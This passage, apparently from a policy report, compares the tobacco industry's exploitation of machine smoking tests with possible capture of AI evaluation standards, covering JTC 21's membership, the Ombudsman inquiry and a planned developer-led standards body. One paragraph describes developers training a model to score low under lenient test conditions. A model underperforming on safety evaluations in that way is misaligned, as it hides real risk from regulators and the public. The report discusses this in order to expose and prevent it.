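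35 × (1 − 0.6) = 14

A smoker who covers every hole and takes a 55-millilitre puff draws all 55 millilitres through the tobacco, about four times as much as the machine does. Total tar per cigarette does not rise by exactly the same factor, because bigger puffs burn the cigarette faster, but it can still be far above the machine's reading.

The companies knew this. In 1975 Philip Morris researchers found that people took larger puffs on Marlboro Lights and got no less smoke from them than from regular Marlboros. Hammond, Collishaw and Callard (2006) concluded from British American Tobacco's documents that the company had designed cigarettes to exploit the test's weaknesses and had hidden its research on the effects from consumers and regulators.

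However, the puff settings dated from 1936, decades before ventilated filters became common. The FTC had chosen them too, and it acknowledged from the start that its test did not measure what a person inhales. The industry could design products around this existing test, keep its findings to itself and help maintain the test as an international standard. This fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, although the companies did not create the flaw for that purpose.

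EU law then made cigarette sales depend on the readings. The EU limited tar to 15 milligrams per cigarette from the end of 1992, 12 from the end of 1997 and 10 from 2004, when it also limited nicotine to 1 milligram and carbon monoxide to 10. Its 2014 tobacco directive kept these limits and prescribed ISO methods for measuring all three. The limits became stricter on paper, but manufacturers could meet them by adding ventilation.

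In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, retested about 100 cigarette brands using a Canadian method, with 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and the filter holes taped shut. The tar readings were at least twice as high as under the ISO method, and for some brands more than 20 times as high. Almost all the brands exceeded the EU limits. An anti-smoking foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, and other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority to remove these cigarettes from sale. It refused because the cigarettes passed the test the law prescribed.

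A Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice as case C-160/20. On 22 February 2022, the EU court ruled that the directive required the ISO methods and that the objections to them did not make it invalid. One objection was that the industry had helped write the standards. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests, but the court held that it does not forbid all industry participation, so the industry's role in ISO's drafting was not enough to invalidate the directive. The court also declined to consider the Dutch measurements because RIVM made them after the EU passed the directive.

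But the ruling left the foundation a way to win. If the ISO texts did not bind the public because the EU had not published them, the Dutch court would have to decide whether the method in use was scientifically suitable for measuring emissions when people smoke cigarettes as intended, and whether it provided a high level of health protection. The Rotterdam court ruled for the foundation in November 2022, and the Dutch authorities appealed.

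Like the smoking machine, an AI test can understate risk because its conditions differ from real use. It might allow one attempt where an attacker would make fifty, or use a plain question where an attacker would try several disguises. A developer could then train its model to do badly under exactly those test conditions. Governments might even lower the threshold from 40 to 30 and mistakenly believe they had made the rule stricter.

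### Studies of standards committees

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and several European countries about international product standards. They found that influence depended heavily on learning about proposals early and having a national body that could present one position. European companies did well in ISO and IEC because each European country has a single, well-organised national body, while the American system is divided among hundreds of private organisations. American companies did better in accounting, where the United States has one central standard-setter. The surveys relied on companies' own accounts of their influence, which may be biased. If the pattern holds for AI, American developers might have less influence in SC 42 than their technical lead would suggest.

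Simcoe (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The time it took to agree on a standard roughly doubled between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe measured commercial interest by how many of the messages on each group's mailing list came from company addresses, and compared standards with documents that set no standard. Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit from a standard. More company participation can therefore delay a text even if nobody weakens it.

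An author's reputation can also affect whether a proposal is published. When the task force received unusually many proposals, its announcement emails replaced some authors' names with "et al.", so well-known authors sometimes went unnamed. Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) used these omissions to separate the effect of a name from the quality of the work. They found that names explained up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between high-status and other authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed an initial screening and received closer scrutiny.

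Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) compared patents that companies had declared essential to a major 3G mobile phone standard with randomly chosen patents on similar technology from the same period. A company's involvement in the standards work predicted whether a patent was declared essential better than the patent's technical importance did. Companies make these declarations themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence about the standard's content.

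Most of this research concerns compatibility standards. There, companies that want different technologies watch one another closely, which gives the public some protection. But AI developers may all prefer a higher evaluation threshold, in which case none would have a reason to object if another proposed it.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part in the committee.

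| Group | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group concludes that industry, counting both corporations and consultancies, holds 55 percent of the seats it could identify. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

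This method is reasonable when the official list is secret, but it is biased toward consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, while civil servants may not mention theirs. The total is also incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts in January 2025.

JTC 21's inclusiveness group surveyed the committee in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible people. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of respondents. ETUC warns that the sample may not be representative. If the 49 people who did not answer were mostly from companies, industry could still have a majority.

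The two counts may not conflict, because the results depend heavily on how consultants are classified. If the survey classed many of them as independents, industry would look much smaller than in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, where corporations other than consultancies make up only 38 percent. Settling the question would require knowing who the consultants' clients are.

Companies can hold a majority of the seats and still not get the outcome they prefer. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. But the committee declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

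National bodies can also reject what a working group has agreed. The group that drafted EN 18286 approved its text unanimously in October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The draft then failed its public enquiry because too few countries supported it and their combined share of the population was too small. JTC 21 had to revise it and put it to a formal vote. The enquiry was a real check on the working group, although the result does not show whether the objectors thought the draft too weak or too strict.

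### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was not doing enough to make JTC 21's work transparent, balanced and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

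The European Commission had already answered some of these points in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, and said it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produced them. In a letter opening an inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman called that position difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

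In February 2026 the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But it said it had no record of experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also said it had no power to interfere in a standard's technical content, as long as it met the legal requirements.

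The Commission rejected the proposed conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. It also refused to treat drafts and minutes like finished standards. It said that drafts do not yet have the legal effect that gives the public a right to see cited standards, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the EU court had not decided whether the public could see minutes and lists of participants.

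The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration. It concludes that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

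The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it is not evidence that JTC 21 is free of industry influence or that companies control the committee. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the office's remit.

### A standards body founded by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in which developers would have a much larger role than they have in JTC 21. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. As of late September 2026, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027.

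The idea for an AI standards body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States set up an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

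The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members.

The developers first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. They now plan to go ahead without federal oversight, and have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. Without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked a threshold could leave. The plan copies FINRA's industry funding but so far lacks the government supervision that makes FINRA more than a trade association.

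Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to the largest companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, so his complaint also serves its interests, but competitors are often the first to notice when a rule favours someone else.

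The body could still be useful, because it might produce a working test much sooner than ISO, and national bodies could later submit that test to SC 42. But if only its founders chose the test's settings, other countries would have good reason to check them before copying the text.

### Why committees need developers

Defenders of industry's role usually argue that only developers know their systems well enough. The Commission makes a version of this argument for JTC 21. The argument is partly right, because developers know how they trained a model, which prompts bring out its abilities and how much a test costs to run. A committee without them could easily require something impossible or pointless.

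Outsiders know more than this defence implies. AI safety institutes and METR have tested frontier models, and virologists understand dangerous experiments better than most software engineers do. Knowledge of models also does not qualify anyone to decide how much epidemic risk the public should accept. Developers should therefore have a large say in how to run a test, but much less in where to set the risk threshold.

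The cigarette case shows another weakness in the argument, which is that experts help a committee only if they share what they know. The tobacco companies knew the most about how people smoked but kept much of it to themselves. A standards body could require any company that proposes a test setting to disclose its own results under that setting and the main alternatives. In the virology example, the committee would see both results, 35 and 55, before it voted.

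### Evidence that a text has been distorted

Researchers have to compare drafts to find distortion. They need to know what changed, who asked for each change, what reasons the requester gave and whether the requester benefited. If the engineer's company argued for one attempt because more would cost too much, a researcher could check the cost and find out how many attempts the company uses in its own tests. A long series of weakly justified changes that all help the same companies would be much stronger evidence of distortion than a single favourable change, which may be a coincidence or a sensible compromise.

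Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 American regulations and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how agencies changed the rules. Agencies appeared to move towards what businesses wanted but not what other groups wanted, and did so more when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The study cannot rule out that businesses simply made better arguments.

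Researchers could do the same for the 1,288 comments on EN 18286 if they had access to them, but CEN and CENELEC currently share working documents only with the bodies that take part in their work. This secrecy protects companies that may be distorting the text and prevents honest participants from showing that they are not.

### Disclosure, funding, review and independent tests

The easiest remedy is to publish each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients. Others could then tell when several speakers represent the same interest. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct currently hinders this by instructing participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Publishing the comments on each draft, with the name of the organisation behind each one, would help even more. Disclosure makes abuse riskier, though it does not remove any company's influence.

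Public money can bring in people whom no company would pay to attend. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation on all subjects, including AI. These groups can hold important positions, as the small-business organisation does by leading the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management. But they have no vote on European Standards, and it is hard for them to influence the national bodies that do. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) reports that 8 of 14 respondents to a survey of member states had no office or contact person to help small businesses, civil society or academics take part in national standardisation.

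CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) explains that JTC 21's inclusiveness group was set up partly to propose ways of measuring progress. Such measures could be misleading if they only count people, because one consumer representative who covers five working groups cannot match a company with a specialist in each. For a frontier standard, paying a few virologists and experienced model testers for two years would probably do more good than filling many seats for one meeting.

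Governments can also review the text before giving it legal effect. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials examined all the draft AI Act standards and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Their checklist includes whether a standard leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and whether its tests are reproducible. A "shall establish thresholds" clause that gives no further detail should fail the first criterion. The Commission cannot rewrite such a clause, but it can refuse to cite the standard. That threat is weaker when the standard is late and companies are waiting for it.

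Government review also fails if officials do not know what to look for. The FTC let cigarette companies advertise machine readings for four decades and withdrew its guidance only in 2008. The EU required laboratories outside the tobacco industry's control to verify the readings. This protected against false reports but not against a bad method, because the laboratories also had to test with the holes open.

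RIVM exposed the problem by changing the test settings. An AI safety institute needs the same freedom to depart from the standard's method, by giving a model more attempts, better tools or reworded questions, and to publish the score. The standard could also require the committee to reconsider the method if models that passed the official test regularly exceed the threshold in the institute's tests. Developers might reasonably object to rules that change after they have trained a model, so a new method could apply only to later models, with an exception for serious dangers.
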